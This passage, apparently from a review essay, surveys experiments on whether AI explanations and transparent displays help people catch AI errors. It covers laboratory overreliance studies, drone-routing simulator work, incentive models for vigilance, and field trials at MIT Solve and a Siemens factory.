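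This result counts against the claim that readable models improve oversight. An unfaithful explanation can't account for it, because the participants saw the entire model. They understood it well enough to imitate it, but they were worse at noticing when it gave an unreasonable answer. However, the study tested only one kind of model in one domain, and the participants were not estate agents, whereas the staff who found the flaw in Rudin's manhole model were familiar with the cables.

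### Teams of people and AI

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Explanations, which are meant to help a person and an AI achieve more together than either would alone, made no significant difference to either figure, and neither did the type of participant.

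Performance did depend on whether people or the AI were better at the task to begin with. When people were better, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one set of experiments. The AI was equally accurate on both tasks.

| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Together |
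|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

They suggest this happens because people who know a task well also know when to trust themselves over the AI. Someone who can barely tell a fake review from a real one also can't tell which of the AI's verdicts to overrule. Companies often install AI where it outperforms their staff, and these are the conditions in which staff have been worst at correcting it.

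*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) argues that this conclusion is too pessimistic because most of the experiments gave people no chance to learn. In a typical experiment, a participant made about 30 decisions in a single session, without practice, and never found out which were right. Only 10 of the 74 articles that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled included groups that received the correct answer after each decision. Berger and colleagues sorted the same 370 results by whether people had received this feedback.

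| Results with AI explanations | Number of results | Compared with the better of person and AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| With feedback | 24 | +0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

The gap is large, and feedback made no clear difference without explanations. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help only if people can learn from experience in which cases the AI is reliable. For example, an operator who finds out that the last five alarms attributed to pressure were false will judge the next one differently.

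The evidence for it is thin, however. The interval for explanations with feedback includes zero, so the data don't firmly establish a gain. None of the 74 articles reported an experiment that randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not, so the studies with feedback may have differed from the others in other ways. The pattern survived when Berger and colleagues adjusted, one at a time, for the factors that Vaccaro's team had recorded, but unrecorded differences could still explain it.

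In an experiment by Marusich and colleagues, every participant learned the correct answer after each decision, but those who also read explanations did no better than those who saw only predictions. About 30% of participants outperformed the AI with predictions alone, and 31% did so with neutral narratives. Feedback therefore doesn't guarantee that explanations will help, although twenty decisions may be too few to learn from.

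Many operators would also find such feedback hard to get. If the AI wrongly advises an operator to keep a pump running, she finds out when it breaks, but if she shuts it down on the AI's advice, she may never learn whether it would have failed.

### Why explanations can fail

One reason is that explanations persuade. Khanna and colleagues argue that a language model writes equally convincing reasons for right and wrong answers, while readers take a good argument as a sign of a right answer. They worked out how accurate each student must have believed the AI to be, given how far the student's points moved. Suppose a student starts with 30 points on the drug that the AI recommends. With an AI that is right 73% of the time and whose errors fall evenly on the other four drugs, Bayes' rule (the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence) gives

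0.30 × 0.73 / (0.30 × 0.73 + 0.70 × 0.27 / 4) = 0.82,

so she should finish with 82 points on it. Students who read explanations of right advice moved as if the AI were 88.2% accurate, which would take her to 93 points. When the advice was wrong, they moved as if it were 79.2% accurate, which would take her to 87.

Most of this overtrust came from the advice itself rather than the explanations. Students who saw correct advice without explanations already behaved as if the AI were 83.9% accurate. Explanations added about four percentage points when the advice was correct and three when it was wrong.

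An explanation may not need to be informative to raise readers' confidence. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) compared real explanations of energy forecasts with uninformative text and found that the mere presence of text raised confidence. But the readers were language models standing in for people, so the result only suggests a hypothesis about human readers.

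Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that information overload contributed to participants' errors in the apartment experiments. Someone busy with the arithmetic of square feet and bathrooms may not notice that three bathrooms are unusual for one bedroom. Consistent with this, participants who saw the formula with all eight features did worst even on ordinary apartments. The researchers also suggest anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number already in mind. In the first two experiments, participants had to guess the model's prediction before giving their own price. Those who could see the formula guessed well, and so started from a figure that was far too high. Persuasion is a poor explanation for the errors, since a list of coefficients contains no argument.

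Checking also takes effort, and people may decide that it isn't worth it. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, treat overreliance as a choice of this kind. In its simplest form, an operator checks a recommendation if

(chance that it is wrong) × (value of catching the mistake) > (effort of checking).

An explanation can help by reducing the effort of checking the AI's recommendation, but many don't. Vasconcelos and colleagues give the example of a reading test, where working through the AI's written reasons takes about as long as reading the passage. A persuasive explanation can also lower the operator's estimate of the chance that the recommendation is wrong. If that estimate falls further than the effort does, she checks less than she would have without an explanation.

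*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) goes further and argues that explanations are useful only as far as they let a person verify the answer. On this view, even a faithful description of the AI's reasoning is not enough, and most tasks don't allow easy verification with any kind of explanation. This fits the apartment experiment well, because the formula shows exactly how the model arrived at a price but gives no independent way to find out what the apartment is worth. It also fits the experiment with medical students, because knowing that a drug lowers a blood fat doesn't settle whether it is the best of the five options.

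Fok's position may be too strict, because some explanations expose an error without confirming the right answer. For example, an operator might see that the pump's points score ignores a second delivery line. She still doesn't know whether the pump will fail, but she knows that one of the reasons for stopping it is bad.

### Tests of remedies

Doctors use checklists and deliberate pauses to stop themselves from accepting the first diagnosis that comes to mind. Psychologists call these *cognitive forcing functions*. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of them on 199 online participants, who looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrate. A scripted AI identified that ingredient correctly in three-quarters of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Each of the others faced one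 of the three forcing functions, and had to make their own choice first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the suggestion.

| Share who found the right ingredient | All meals | Meals the AI got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| Suggestion and explanation shown at once | 56% | 8% |
| Forced to think first | 57% | 27% |

Forcing people to think more than tripled the share of errors they corrected, and the three methods worked about equally well. But people still corrected far fewer errors than they would have avoided by working alone. They also lost something elsewhere. Since overall performance barely changed, success on the meals the AI got right must have dropped, from about 72% to about 67%. The forced pause moved people from overreliance towards underreliance, which is worth doing only if the errors they catch matter more than the good advice they reject. (The experiment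 had no group that saw suggestions without explanations, so it can't show how much of the fall from 49% to 8% was due to the explanations.)

Buçinca and colleagues also compared participants who enjoy mental effort with those who don't. Both groups became better at finding the right ingredient when the AI was wrong, but only those who enjoy mental effort improved significantly on the full task, which included choosing the best replacement. An operator at the end of a night shift may respond more like the participants who don't enjoy mental effort.

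Asking people to decide first had mixed results in other experiments. When Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had participants price all the apartments before seeing the model, those who saw its formula were no longer worse at correcting its mistakes, but they weren't better either. The medical students also all answered before seeing any advice, and the explanations still pulled them away from correct answers. Writing down an answer makes people look at the case, which may be enough for them to notice an unusual detail such as an extra bathroom, but it protects them less against a good argument for the wrong drug.

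In their last experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues warned participants in red when an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Participants then corrected the model more, and seeing its formula no longer made them significantly worse at correcting it. The researchers suggest training a second model to detect unusual cases. In the experiment they had chosen the unusual apartments themselves, whereas a real detector would miss some cases and raise false alarms about others.

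Another common suggestion is to show the AI's uncertainty. Half the medical students saw a single recommended drug, and half saw the top two with percentages, such as 70% and 30%. Khanna and colleagues report that the percentages made explanations more harmful. When the AI was wrong, explanations lowered accuracy by 6.6 percentage points among students who saw percentages and by 3.1 among those who did not. The evidence for this conclusion looks weak, because each estimate has a standard error of more than two percentage points and the difference could easily be chance. Students who saw percentages and explanations also did better when the AI was wrong than students who saw a single drug and explanations, putting 11.6% of their points on the correct drug rather than 7.3%. They did worse when the AI was right, with 91.7% against 95.6%.

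The most encouraging results came from making explanations easy to check. Vasconcelos and colleagues ran five studies in which a total of 731 people tried to find the way out of a maze with help from a scripted AI. In easy mazes, explanations made no difference to overreliance, as in much earlier research. In harder mazes, where solving the maze alone took much more effort than following the explanation, explanations reduced overreliance. The easier the explanation was to understand, the more overreliance fell. It also fell when the researchers paid participants more for correct answers, which supports the idea that people weigh effort against reward.

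Clearer explanations suit mazes unusually well because a route is hard to find, but anyone can follow a proposed one and see whether it hits a wall. Some industrial decisions are similar. An operator can check a proposed sequence of valve changes against a plant diagram much faster than she could devise it, and an inspector told where a weld has gas holes can look at that spot. But an operator can't check a prediction that a pump will fail next week in this way, so the maze results give little reason to expect that a clearer explanation would help with such tasks.

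Khanna and colleagues propose showing explanations selectively, either when the AI is very confident or only to less competent users, who gain most from correction. They calculate that either policy would do more good than explaining everything. But the calculation reuses data from their experiment, and nobody has tested the policies on new people. The second policy would leave the most competent doctors with the least information about the system they are supposed to supervise, and it might conflict with transparency rules such as the EU's.

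### What people say and how they perform

In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, users' opinions were a poor guide to which explanations designers should use. Participants who trusted the AI more, or liked using it more, were worse at finding the right ingredient when the AI was wrong. The designs that forced participants to think helped them catch more errors than the simple designs did, but on average participants rated those designs as more complex.

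People's reported confidence was no more reliable. In the first apartment experiment, people who saw the simple formula said they were more confident in the model than people who saw the opaque eight-feature one. But they followed its predictions no more closely, and the difference in confidence disappeared when the researchers repeated the experiment. When the AI gave the medical students wrong advice, those who also read its reasons showed more confidence, by concentrating their points more heavily on a few drugs, and were less accurate than those who saw only the advice.

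Greater understanding doesn't necessarily change decisions either. Marusich and colleagues describe an earlier study by Martens and others, in which language models turned charts of influential inputs into short stories. Readers found the stories more convincing than the charts about nine times in ten, and they understood the model's reasoning much better, both on tests and in their own opinion. Yet they agreed with the AI as often as before. Similarly, people in the apartment experiments could predict the model but not correct it.

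Satisfaction may be the weakest measure of how useful an explanation is. Lukassen and colleagues cite experiments by Shymanski and others in which people were as satisfied with explanations that contained no useful information as with ones they could act on. A company that chose a display by surveying its operators' satisfaction could therefore pick the one that helps them catch the fewest mistakes.

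## Simulator experiments with operators of vehicles and control rooms

Most participants in the laboratory experiments had little training and made at most a few dozen decisions. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have run longer experiments using simulations of jobs such as directing drones, navigating ships and running nuclear plants. They call a display *transparent* if it helps the operator understand a system's plan, the reasons for it and its predicted result. In the task they have studied most closely, more transparent displays have made people faster and better at accepting right advice, but not reliably better at rejecting wrong advice.

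### Three levels of transparency

Many of these displays follow a model Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) developed for the US Army Research Laboratory in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*. Situation awareness is a person's knowledge of what is going on in a changing environment and what is likely to happen next. The model defines three levels of information that a system could give an operator.

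Suppose a system has to send either a drone or a ground vehicle to search an area, and recommends the drone.

| Level | What the operator sees |
|---|---|
| 1. What the system is doing | Send the drone. Arrival time counts for 80% of the choice, fuel for 10% and the risk of detection for 10%. |
| 2. Why | The drone is faster. The ground vehicle uses less fuel and is harder to detect. |
| 3. What it expects, and how sure it is | The drone will arrive in 20 minutes, with no weather delay, and the ground vehicle in 30. Confidence: 90%. |

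But the operator's map shows a thunderstorm on the drone's route that will add 14 minutes. The drone would arrive after 34 minutes, so the recommendation is wrong. With only Level 1 on the screen, she could discover this by calculating both arrival times herself. With Level 3, she can see the error without calculating, because the forecast includes no weather delay even though there is a storm on the route.

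An operator doesn't always need all three levels. Chen and colleagues suggest that someone short of time might manage with the proposed action and the expected outcome. They don't expect transparency to always increase trust, since an operator who can see that a system is unreliable ought to trust it less. They expect the extra information to increase the operator's workload unless the display takes over some of the calculation. Designers can use the model to decide what to display, but they need experiments to find out whether displaying it improves decisions.

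### Choosing between two vehicles

Mercado, Rupp and colleagues ran an early test, described in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (2016). Participants played an operator directing a mixed team of unmanned vehicles (UxVs) while a software agent recommended plans. Participants judged the plans more accurately when the display showed more of the agent's reasoning, without taking longer or reporting a higher workload.

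Monica Tatasciore, Shayne Loft and their colleagues at the University of Western Australia have since run a series of experiments on a similar task. On each mission, the participant chooses between two vehicles by comparing their arrival times, fuel use and risk of detection. Symbols on a map mark conditions, such as rain, that change these figures. A scripted aid called the Recommender suggests a vehicle. Its wrong advice either leaves out a condition or miscalculates its effect.

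The least transparent display shows only how much weight the Recommender gives to each factor. The most transparent one adds bar charts of the Recommender's figures for both vehicles, with a symbol and a number for every condition it took into account, so an operator can spot an error as a missing symbol or a wrong number. The participants, mostly students, spend more than half an hour on training and practice and find out after every mission whether they chose correctly.

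*Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023) compared a moderately transparent display with a highly transparent one. The Recommender was reliable on 65% of missions for half the participants and 90% for the others. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) compared low with high transparency and also tested whether showing the Recommender's confidence helped. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) reported two experiments that also let participants choose the level of transparency. The arrows in the table run from the less transparent display to the more transparent one.

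| Experiment | Participants | Reliability of advice | Correct acceptances | Correct rejections | Time per correct decision | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gegoff and colleagues | 193 | 65% or 90% | 88% → 94% | No clear change | 18.0 → 13.5 s | 57.6 → 53.0 (out of 100) |
| Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, group without confidence ratings | 64 | 75% | 85% → 91% | 72% → 73% | 11.9 → 10.7 s | 4.6 → 4.3 (out of 10) |
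| Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, first experiment | 73 | 80% | 88% → 92% | No clear change | No clear change | Not compared |
| Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, second experiment | 88 | 80% | Higher | No clear change | Faster | No clear change |

(Gegoff and colleagues counted an acceptance as correct only if the participant also judged correctly whether the Recommender's information was accurate.)

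Chen and colleagues' worry about workload was not borne out here, perhaps because symbols and bar charts are quicker to read than text. A good display was quicker to use than a mediocre one, but in *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025), the group with no explanatory display was quicker still. That group took 14.2 seconds per correct decision, compared with 17.8 seconds for people with a moderately or highly transparent display.

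### Why people didn't catch more errors

In the 2024 experiment, 75 of every 100 recommendations were right and 25 were wrong. Given the rates in the table, participants made about 82 correct decisions per 100 missions with the less transparent display and 86.5 with the more transparent one. Nearly all of the increase came from accepting right advice more often, and only 0.25 decisions per 100 missions came from rejecting wrong advice more often.

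The researchers used *signal detection theory* to separate two things that affect these rates: how well people tell right advice from wrong, and how inclined they are to agree with any advice. Write *H* for the share of right advice that people accept and *F* for the share of wrong advice that they accept. The function *z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so that *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.84) is about 1. Then

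*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)].

A higher *d*′ means better discrimination, and a more negative *c* means a stronger tendency to agree. With the group averages from the table, *d*′ rises from 1.62 to 1.95, while *c* moves from −0.23 to −0.36. (The published values of *d*′ are somewhat higher because the researchers calculated it for each person before averaging.)

People therefore got better at telling right advice from wrong. If their tendency to agree had stayed the same, this improvement would have raised correct acceptances to 89% and correct rejections to 77%. But they also became more inclined to agree, so correct acceptances rose to 91% and correct rejections stayed at 73%.

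Agreeing more often was reasonable if the only goal was to choose the right vehicle as often as possible. Because three-quarters of the advice was right, participants would have scored slightly higher by agreeing even more. Agreeing more often would be a poor strategy where accepting bad advice does much more harm than rejecting good advice.

The participants' practice missions without the Recommender give a rough idea of how they would have done alone. They chose the right vehicle 84% of the time and took 14 seconds. The Recommender with the less transparent display therefore saved time but didn't clearly improve their accuracy. When its advice was wrong, they chose correctly only 73% of the time, so the bad advice may have caused some mistakes. However, they had only 20 practice missions, and the missions with wrong advice may have been harder.

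Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues pooled six of their group's experiments, including their own two. The more transparent displays led to more correct acceptances, faster decisions, lower workload and greater trust. They also made people more inclined to agree, and they did not improve correct rejections. This is strong evidence about one task, but it all comes from the same research group. A 2021 study of a similar task by Bhaskara and others found fewer correct rejections and poorer discrimination when transparency increased.

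Participants who could choose how transparent the display was made no more accurate decisions than when the researchers set the level. The team had hoped that people would read the extra information more carefully if they had asked for it. Participants asked for the more transparent display on only 41% of missions, mainly ones they thought were difficult, and did not ask more often when the stakes were higher. However, Hood (2023), in *The Devil You Don't Know*, found that experienced professionals doing a different kind of task were more accurate when they could choose how much explanation to receive, whichever level they chose.

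### Reviews and studies of experts

A systematic review by Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022) and a meta-analysis by Sargent, Walters and Wickens (2023) cover a wider range of tasks, including air traffic control, search and rescue, and process control. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft summarise both as evidence that transparency can make people's use of advice more accurate without slowing them down or adding to their workload.

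Studies of experts are more relevant to real control rooms than studies of students. Skraaning and Jamieson, in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (2019), tested transparency in a full-scope simulator of a nuclear power plant. Other researchers have studied experts who navigate ships, supervise automated cars or manoeuvre with soldiers. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft report that transparency generally improved performance in these studies. The benefits are therefore less likely to be limited to students, but neither these results nor the reviews' overall finding shows that people catch more errors.

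### Why the results look better than in classification experiments

Explanations improved performance by only 0.09 standard deviations on average in the classification experiments. In the 2024 vehicle experiment, the more transparent display improved discrimination by 0.39 standard deviations, or 0.32 among people who also saw confidence ratings. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the vehicle experiment measured a different outcome and compared two displays rather than an explanation with no explanation. Correct rejections hardly changed in the vehicle experiment, so the contrast largely disappears on that measure, but the gain in discrimination still needs an explanation.

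Part of the reason may be that people need practice to read a more transparent display, and a short online experiment ends before they have had enough. In both experiments by Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, the more transparent display gave no advantage to people who used it in the first block of missions. Among people who used it in the last block, it led to more correct acceptances, and in the second experiment it also improved discrimination by 0.60 standard deviations. This evidence is tentative because the second experiment compared different people, with about 30 in each group.

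Participants also received feedback after every mission, which fits the argument by Berger and colleagues that explanations help only when people can learn from the results. But no experiment in the series compared participants with and without feedback.

Knowing how reliable the advice is seems a less likely reason. Participants usually heard only a general description of the Recommender's reliability, such as highly reliable but not perfect. In the 2024 experiment, half of them also saw a confidence rating on each mission, and the researchers told them that "highly confident" meant 90% and "somewhat confident" meant 60%. These ratings were accurate, but the people who saw them did no better overall than those who didn't.

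The displays might also have helped by giving people better information about the vehicles. To test this, Gegoff and colleagues (2025) had 142 people do the task both with and without recommendations. When there was a recommendation, people with an explanatory display chose correctly 91% of the time, significantly more often than people without one. When there was no recommendation, the display made no significant difference. This suggests that the display helped people use the advice, though the difference between the two effects could easily be due to chance.

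The team did not test the two reasons that matter most for learned models. One is that operators could check the displays against facts on the map. In Vasconcelos and colleagues' maze experiments, explanations reduced overreliance when they made checking easier, which suggests that this is important. The other is that people designed the explanations. The bar charts always showed the calculation that produced the advice, so they were faithful and every error was visible on the screen. A post-hoc explanation of a neural network may show no sign of the network's mistake. Researchers could test this by giving people the same advice with the kind of ranking usually provided with such a network.

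Even under these favourable conditions, people accepted about 27% of the wrong recommendations. Operators could well do worse with explanations that are less faithful or harder to check.

### The vigilance problem

As a system becomes more reliable, its operator has less reason to check it. An operator who has seen hundreds of correct recommendations may look less closely at the next one. This may be a sensible use of her time, but it makes her more likely to miss the rare error.

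Gegoff and colleagues (2023) tested whether transparency could prevent overreliance on a more reliable system and found that it did not. With the highly transparent display, people rejected 76% of wrong recommendations when the Recommender was 65% reliable, but only 65% when it was 90% reliable. With the moderately transparent display, people rejected about the same share from the 90% reliable Recommender, 67%. High transparency did prevent underreliance on the less reliable system. With the moderately transparent display, people accepted correct recommendations less often when the Recommender was 65% reliable than when it was 90% reliable, but with the highly transparent display there was no significant difference.

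The fall from 76% to 65% is not firmly established. It was significant in a planned comparison, but the broader test found no significant effect of reliability on correct rejections. Participants in the 90% group also saw at most 12 wrong recommendations in 120 missions. The confidence ratings in the 2024 experiment provide better evidence, because the same people saw both ratings. Participants rejected 74% of wrong recommendations when the Recommender's rating was "somewhat confident" and 64% when it was "highly confident". The more transparent display did not significantly reduce this difference.

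A more reliable system can be safer overall even if the operator catches a smaller share of its errors. Suppose that 35 of every 100 recommendations are wrong and she catches 76% of them, so she misses about 8. If only 10 are wrong and she catches 65%, she misses 3 or 4. She would have to catch less than 16% of those 10 to miss more errors than with the less reliable system. But if she checks every recommendation, she does the same work to catch 6 or 7 errors per 100 recommendations instead of about 27.

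The pay needed to keep people checking for AI errors rises sharply as those errors become rarer, according to an economic model by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the Wharton business school. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative reported their analysis in 2026.

A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose an employer can't see whether an operator checks a recommendation, only whether something goes wrong afterwards. The employer pays her *w* if nothing goes wrong and nothing if something does. Checking costs her effort worth *e* and catches every error, and a recommendation is wrong with probability *p*. If she checks, she ends up with *w* − *e*. If she doesn't, she gets (1 − *p*)*w* on average. She will therefore check only if

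*w* − *e* > (1 − *p*)*w*, which means *w* > *e*/*p*.

If the effort of checking, *e*, is worth $1, the employer has to pay more than $10 per recommendation when 10% are wrong, and more than $100 when 1% are wrong. Checking also prevents fewer failures as the system improves. If the error rate is *p* and each failure costs *L*, checking saves the employer *pL* per recommendation on average, so it is worth paying for only if *pL* > *e*/*p*, or *L* > *e*/*p*². With an error rate of 1%, a failure would have to cost more than $10,000. At that error rate, checking prevents more damage than the effort is worth whenever a failure costs more than $100, so for failures that cost between $100 and $10,000, checking would be worthwhile but the employer would not pay enough for it.

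Bastani and Cachon conclude that an organisation in this position may reasonably delay adopting the AI, let it run unsupervised and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. They recommend rewarding oversight explicitly and using AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, so that people know when to check. The confidence ratings in the vehicle experiment also helped people judge when to check. When the Recommender's confidence rating was lower, people were more sceptical and caught more of its errors, but they also rejected more of its good advice.

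## Field studies and deployed systems

In the vehicle experiments, researchers scripted the aid's mistakes, whereas operators at work face a real model's mistakes, often on cases where nobody can immediately tell who was right. Two experiments have tested explanations on tasks taken directly from people's jobs, one with written reasons and one with heat maps, and had opposite results. Reports on systems in daily use cover more kinds of work, but cause and effect are harder to establish from them.

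### Written reasons at MIT Solve

MIT Solve, a programme at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, runs yearly competitions for projects with a social purpose and rejects about half the entries in a first screening. In *The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), 228 people screened 48 entries drawn at random from the 531 in a 2024 competition on health equity. An entry had to meet five criteria, three of which Solve's staff regard as factual: whether the project has at least a prototype, addresses the competition's question and uses technology. The other two are matters of judgement about whether the application is complete and understandable, and whether it is good enough to deserve a reviewer's time.

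OpenAI's GPT-4 assessed every entry on each criterion and wrote about 200 words of reasons. It recommended rejecting 28 of the 48 entries. The researchers randomly assigned each screener to two of three conditions: working alone, seeing GPT-4's verdict on each criterion, or seeing the verdicts with the reasons. A timer counted down two and a half minutes for each entry. The table gives the share of the 3,002 decisions that matched GPT-4's recommendation.

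| GPT-4's recommendation | Working alone | Verdicts only | Verdicts and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass (20 entries) | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Reject on a factual criterion (11 entries) | 59% | 82% | 79% |
| Reject on a matter of judgement (17 entries) | 24% | 44% | 56% |
| All entries | 54% | 73% | 75% |

The reasons made a clear difference only when GPT-4 rejected an entry on a matter of judgement, which is where people working alone disagreed with it most. Over all entries, the reasons raised agreement by two points. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane and Boussioux, 2025) reports an increase of 19 percentage points, but that figure compares people who had AI advice with people who had none, so it doesn't measure the effect of the reasons.

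More agreement is an improvement only if the advice is good. Wright (2026), *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, describes a newer version of the research that compares the screeners' decisions with those of an independent expert panel. Measured against the panel, recommendations improved decisions only when they came without written reasons. The reasons led screeners to reject substantially more entries that the panel would have advanced. They also led screeners to advance fewer entries that the panel would have rejected, according to *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a summary by the consultancy Okoone. In a competition looking for unusual ideas, that reduction does not make up for the good entries lost.

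The April 2025 version has a different test of quality. Solve's judges separately rated the entries. If a screening works, the entries that pass should have higher ratings than those that fail. The gaps below come from the researchers' regression.

| Rating by Solve's judges | Gap when people worked alone | Gap with verdicts only | Gap with verdicts and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
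| Innovativeness | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Feasibility | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Impact | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.29 |

On this test, both kinds of AI advice helped, and the differences between them are small enough to be due to chance. The finding that written reasons add nothing to unexplained advice therefore holds on both tests. The stronger finding, that people with written reasons did no better than people with no AI, holds only when the expert panel is the standard.

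How much harm the reasons did also depends on how strict the AI was. GPT-4 scored each entry on each criterion, and the researchers counted anything below 75% as a failure so that it would reject more than half the entries, as Solve wanted. They call this threshold somewhat arbitrary. With a lower one, the AI would have had fewer rejections to justify. Although there were thousands of decisions, the extra compliance came from only 17 entries, so another 17 might have given a noticeably different figure.

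Of the 228 screeners, 156 were students and 72 were experts (Solve's staff, reviewers and affiliates), though Wright describes them as experienced evaluators. Overall, AI advice changed the experts' decisions about as much as the students'.

In the newest version, Lane and colleagues argue that the reasons swayed people because screeners accepted persuasive text instead of checking for themselves. They also point to the consistency of GPT-4's reasons across criteria, which readers may have taken as a sign of quality. The evidence from mouse clicks is weaker. In the April version, Lane and colleagues report that people who saw reasons for a factual rejection were more likely to overrule it if they clicked around the entry more. Their regression supports a narrower claim, that heavier clickers who saw the reasons were still slightly less likely to pass an entry, though this tendency was much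 weaker than among people working alone. The coefficient for clicking is −0.394 for people working alone, and the reasons add 0.285, which leaves −0.109.

### Heat maps in a factory and in radiology

Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, ran two experiments, one at a Siemens factory in Switzerland and one online with radiologists in the United States. In the factory, 48 workers judged photographs of 200 circuit boards, 28 of them defective, at about their normal inspection pace. Online, 113 radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, seven of which showed at least one. Everyone saw an AI score from 0 to 100 and knew that a score below 90 meant a suspected fault. Half, chosen at random, also saw a heat map marking the suspicious parts of the image.

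| | Factory, score only | Factory, score and map | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, score and map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Right AI verdicts accepted | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong AI verdicts overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

(Balanced accuracy is the average of two shares: the faulty cases that a person identified and the sound ones that she cleared.)

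These effects are large, at roughly 1.0 standard deviation in the factory and 0.5 among the radiologists, compared with 0.09 in the pooled laboratory studies. The heat maps didn't slow anyone down. Factory workers took about five seconds per board with or without them.

Most of the gain came from accepting more of the AI's correct verdicts. The published accuracy of the factory AI implies that it was wrong on five boards out of 200. With the map, workers on average accepted about ten more of the 195 correct verdicts and overruled about 0.5 more of the five wrong ones. The radiologists' AI was wrong on five X-rays out of 50. Radiologists with the map accepted about four more correct verdicts and overruled slightly fewer wrong ones. Five errors are too few to show that the maps made radiologists worse at catching them, but there is no sign that they got better. They improved by raising fewer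 false alarms about healthy lungs.

The factory result is more encouraging for oversight because workers with the map rejected more of the AI's errors and fewer of its correct verdicts. They also found about three more of the 28 defective boards. However, nobody in either experiment worked without AI. Workers who had only the score did worse than the AI alone (95.6%), so the map helped partly by stopping them from overruling a system that was nearly always right. There is also a commercial interest, because at least one of the researchers later moved to EthonAI, a Zurich company that sells AI to manufacturers.

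### Why the results differ

Expertise does not seem to explain the difference. Senoner and colleagues chose people who did the job for a living, but when they repeated the factory task with untrained online workers, the heat map still raised balanced accuracy by 6.3 points. At Solve, professionals and students reacted to the AI in much the same way.

A better explanation is that a heat map shows people where to look. A worker who sees only a score of 70 knows that something may be wrong on the board and has about ten seconds to find it. The map points her to one component, and she can see whether it is missing. Two hundred words on why an application isn't good enough don't point the reader to anything that would settle the question. Vasconcelos and colleagues found the same distinction in their maze experiments, where explanations reduced overreliance if they made checking easy. It also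 fits the radiologists' results, since a faint patch on an X-ray is harder to judge by eye than a missing component.

The comparison groups also differed. At Solve, even screeners who received "unexplained" advice saw which criterion an entry had failed, while the factory workers in the comparison group saw only a score. Screeners who learned that GPT-4 had found no prototype could look for one in the application, which may be why the reasons added nothing on factual criteria.

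If this is right, the heat maps helped by showing workers where to look, and could have done so without accurately reflecting the AI's reasons. A separate program that circled odd-looking components, with no connection to the AI's score, might have helped just as much. The experiment can't separate the value of seeing the AI's reasons from the value of a second tool that finds defects. Showing some workers these circles instead of the heat map could separate the two. Similarly, Solve could give its screeners the relevant passage of the application instead of an argument.

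Research in hospitals is just as divided. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review, found that 76 of 87 studies comparing people with and without AI reported mostly positive results. Explanations and displays of uncertainty, which 53 studies included, had both good and bad effects.

*LLMs, Compliance, and Decision-Making in Organizations* (2026) is the registration for a trial at a large shrimp farm in China, where workers receive AI recommendations on when to harvest each pond. Some workers can also ask a chatbot about the reasons for a recommendation. The researchers plan to use daily pond records, which should let them study the results of workers' decisions as well as compliance.

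### Faults found before use

Outside experiments, a readable system might help its developers find faults before anyone relies on it, help operators catch its errors on the job, and help people affected by a decision contest it. The clearest cases are of developers finding faults.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes the best-known case, a 1990s project that used hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that doctors could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. A neural network made the most accurate predictions. But another team had trained a rule-learning program on the same data, and one of its rules was that asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying.

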